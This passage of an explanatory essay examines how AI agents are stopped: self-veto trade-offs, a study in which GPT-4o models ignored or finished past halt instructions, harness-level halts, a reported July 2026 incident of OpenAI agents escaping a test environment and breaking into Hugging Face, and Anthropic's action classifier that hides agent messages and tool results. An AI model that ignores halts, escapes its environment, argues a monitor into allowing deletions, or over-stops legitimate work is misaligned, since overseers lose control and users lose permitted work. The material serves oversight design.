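Astra didn't simply become more timid, because it gained 56 points on one side and lost 15 on the other. It must have been able to tell many of the cases apart already. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often stopping is right. If s is the share of decisions where the agent should stop, and wrongly carrying on is c times as bad as wrongly failing to, the permission helps when

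0.56 × s × c > 0.15 × (1 − s)

If wrongly carrying on is as bad as wrongly stopping (c = 1), the veto helps overall only when more than 21% of decisions call for a stop (s > 21%). In the benchmark, s was about 17%, so Astra gained about 29 correct no-go decisions but lost about 37 correct go decisions. If only one decision in a hundred calls for a stop, wrongly carrying on has to be about 27 times as bad as wrongly stopping for the veto to help. It easily could be that bad when the action is deleting a shared database, but it probably isn't when the action is running one more statistical test.

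No single wording worked for every model. In a follow-up with two models, stating the rule without mentioning completion raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's no-go accuracy by 25 points to 44%, with almost no loss of go accuracy. The same wording lowered Astra's go accuracy by 42 points. A builder can't assume that a prompt that improves restraint in one model will work in another.

### Asking an agent to stop

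In the self-checks described so far, the agent has to notice the problem without help. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests whether agents stop when something else tells them to. An agent logged in to a server and ran a series of harmless commands to check the server's health. After the first or second command, it received an instruction to halt, issue no further commands and report back. The instruction appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

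OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the halt when it came in the output. When it came in the conversation, they mentioned it every time, but only after finishing the job. On the same server, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the trials show that an agent can acknowledge a halt and still carry on.

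Ignoring a halt in a command's output is also partly defensible, because an attacker can put text there and agents should be suspicious of instructions from such places. This defense is weaker for the halt in the conversation.

These agents had a full turn in which they could have done nothing, but they ran the next command. The race model describes a different kind of failure, in which a person who fails to stop a button press has usually run out of time.

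Munirathinam then changed the harness so that it scanned every tool result for the halt message and ended the agent's loop when it found one. With six models on a simulated task, this worked in all 120 trials, while only asking the model to stop worked in 28 of 120. The perfect score was expected because the model never got another turn, but it does show that the program ran without faults. However, anyone who can get the halt message into a tool result can shut the agent down.

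The motor system's stop works more like the changed harness than like the request. The STN can strengthen the brake on a movement that other parts of the brain are still driving. In the rat recordings, one output nucleus responded to the stop signal more than 100 ms before the movement-related activity in the striatum fell. The stop acted downstream of the cells producing the movement and didn't depend on their activity falling first.

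But the decision to stop still came from the same brain. The comparison between inhibitory control and a prompt leaves out the difference between who decides on a stop and where the stop takes effect.

| | The actor has to comply | The stop acts downstream of the actor |
|---|---|---|
| The actor decides to stop | An agent reviews its rules and is trusted to obey them | A person stops a button press |
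| Something else decides | A message tells the agent to halt | The harness ends the loop, or a classifier blocks the call |

A builder can move the rule-review prompt into the right-hand column. If the agent writes that a person should decide, the harness can refuse to run the call until a person has. This would stop the agent from ignoring a correct verdict, but it wouldn't help when the verdict is wrong, as in the two supermarket failures.

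A downstream stop also has to cover every route to the effect. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines, Perez (2026) warns that stopping an agent system at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that the system may work around the attempt. Perez describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face's defences didn't depend on the agents' cooperation or on knowing that the intruders were agents.

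### Keeping the agent's argument from the classifier

A second model used as a check isn't necessarily independent of the agent, because what the agent writes may sway its decision. For example, before deleting remote branches, an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier. A classifier that reads this claim may accept it and allow the deletion, repeating the agent's mistake.

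For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier sees the session. In the design it described in March 2026, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It should judge, in Anthropic's words, "what the agent did, not what the agent said". The harness also removes the results of tool calls, such as web pages and files, because attackers hide instructions in them. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it sees the agent try to send the passwords.

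When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence, though the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. The classifier caught dangerous actions most often when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

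The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got its information. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The agent may have looked up the right job, guessed from a similar name or made up the ID, but the classifier receives the same command in each case. It also can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad plan. Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a separate, complementary check.

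Helper agents create another gap. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the helper's record. The classifier would then treat an agent's words as the user's, and everything the helper did would look authorised. Anthropic deals with this by checking the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's own words are still in the record.

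Even so, hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier removes only one reason the two might make the same mistake. The classifier in that version was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so when the agent was also a Claude model, they probably shared much of their training. If both had learned that "clean up" usually covers remote branches, the classifier could make the same mistake without seeing the agent's argument. Comparing its misses with those of a classifier from another company would show how much shared training matters.

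### Where only the agent can look

Agents still need self-restraint where outside checks cannot stop them. In *DMAIC-Bench*, the program that hands out data can withhold later batches until a check has passed. But in 40 of the 49 tasks that called for stopping or changing route, the agent already had all the data it needed for the forbidden analysis, so only its own judgement could prevent the mistake. Much ordinary work also depends on the agent's judgement. For example, auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without asking the classifier, and no gate on tool calls examines the advice in an agent's final answer.

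The agent also has information that Anthropic hides from the classifier. Suppose the list of branches includes the note "keep until Friday's release". The agent has read the note, but the classifier receives only a command to delete the branch. If the user asked to delete old remote branches, the classifier has no basis for blocking the command, and the agent is the only part of the system that can object.

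Training and prompting can improve this restraint. Peng and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 16 genetics tasks, with instructions that spelled out the consequences of a failed check. The models made the right no-go decision in 62 of 72 cases. That is far better than the industrial results, although the subject and several other conditions also differed. When the instructions left out the consequences, the models did worse on one kind of genetic study and just as well on the other.

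If the agent says "stop", the harness should hold the call, because the agent may have information that no other check has. If the agent says "proceed", the harness should still send the call to the classifier, which should ignore the agent's verdict. A poor self-check can then waste time by stopping too often, as Astra did on some go decisions, but it can't let through a call that the classifier would have blocked.
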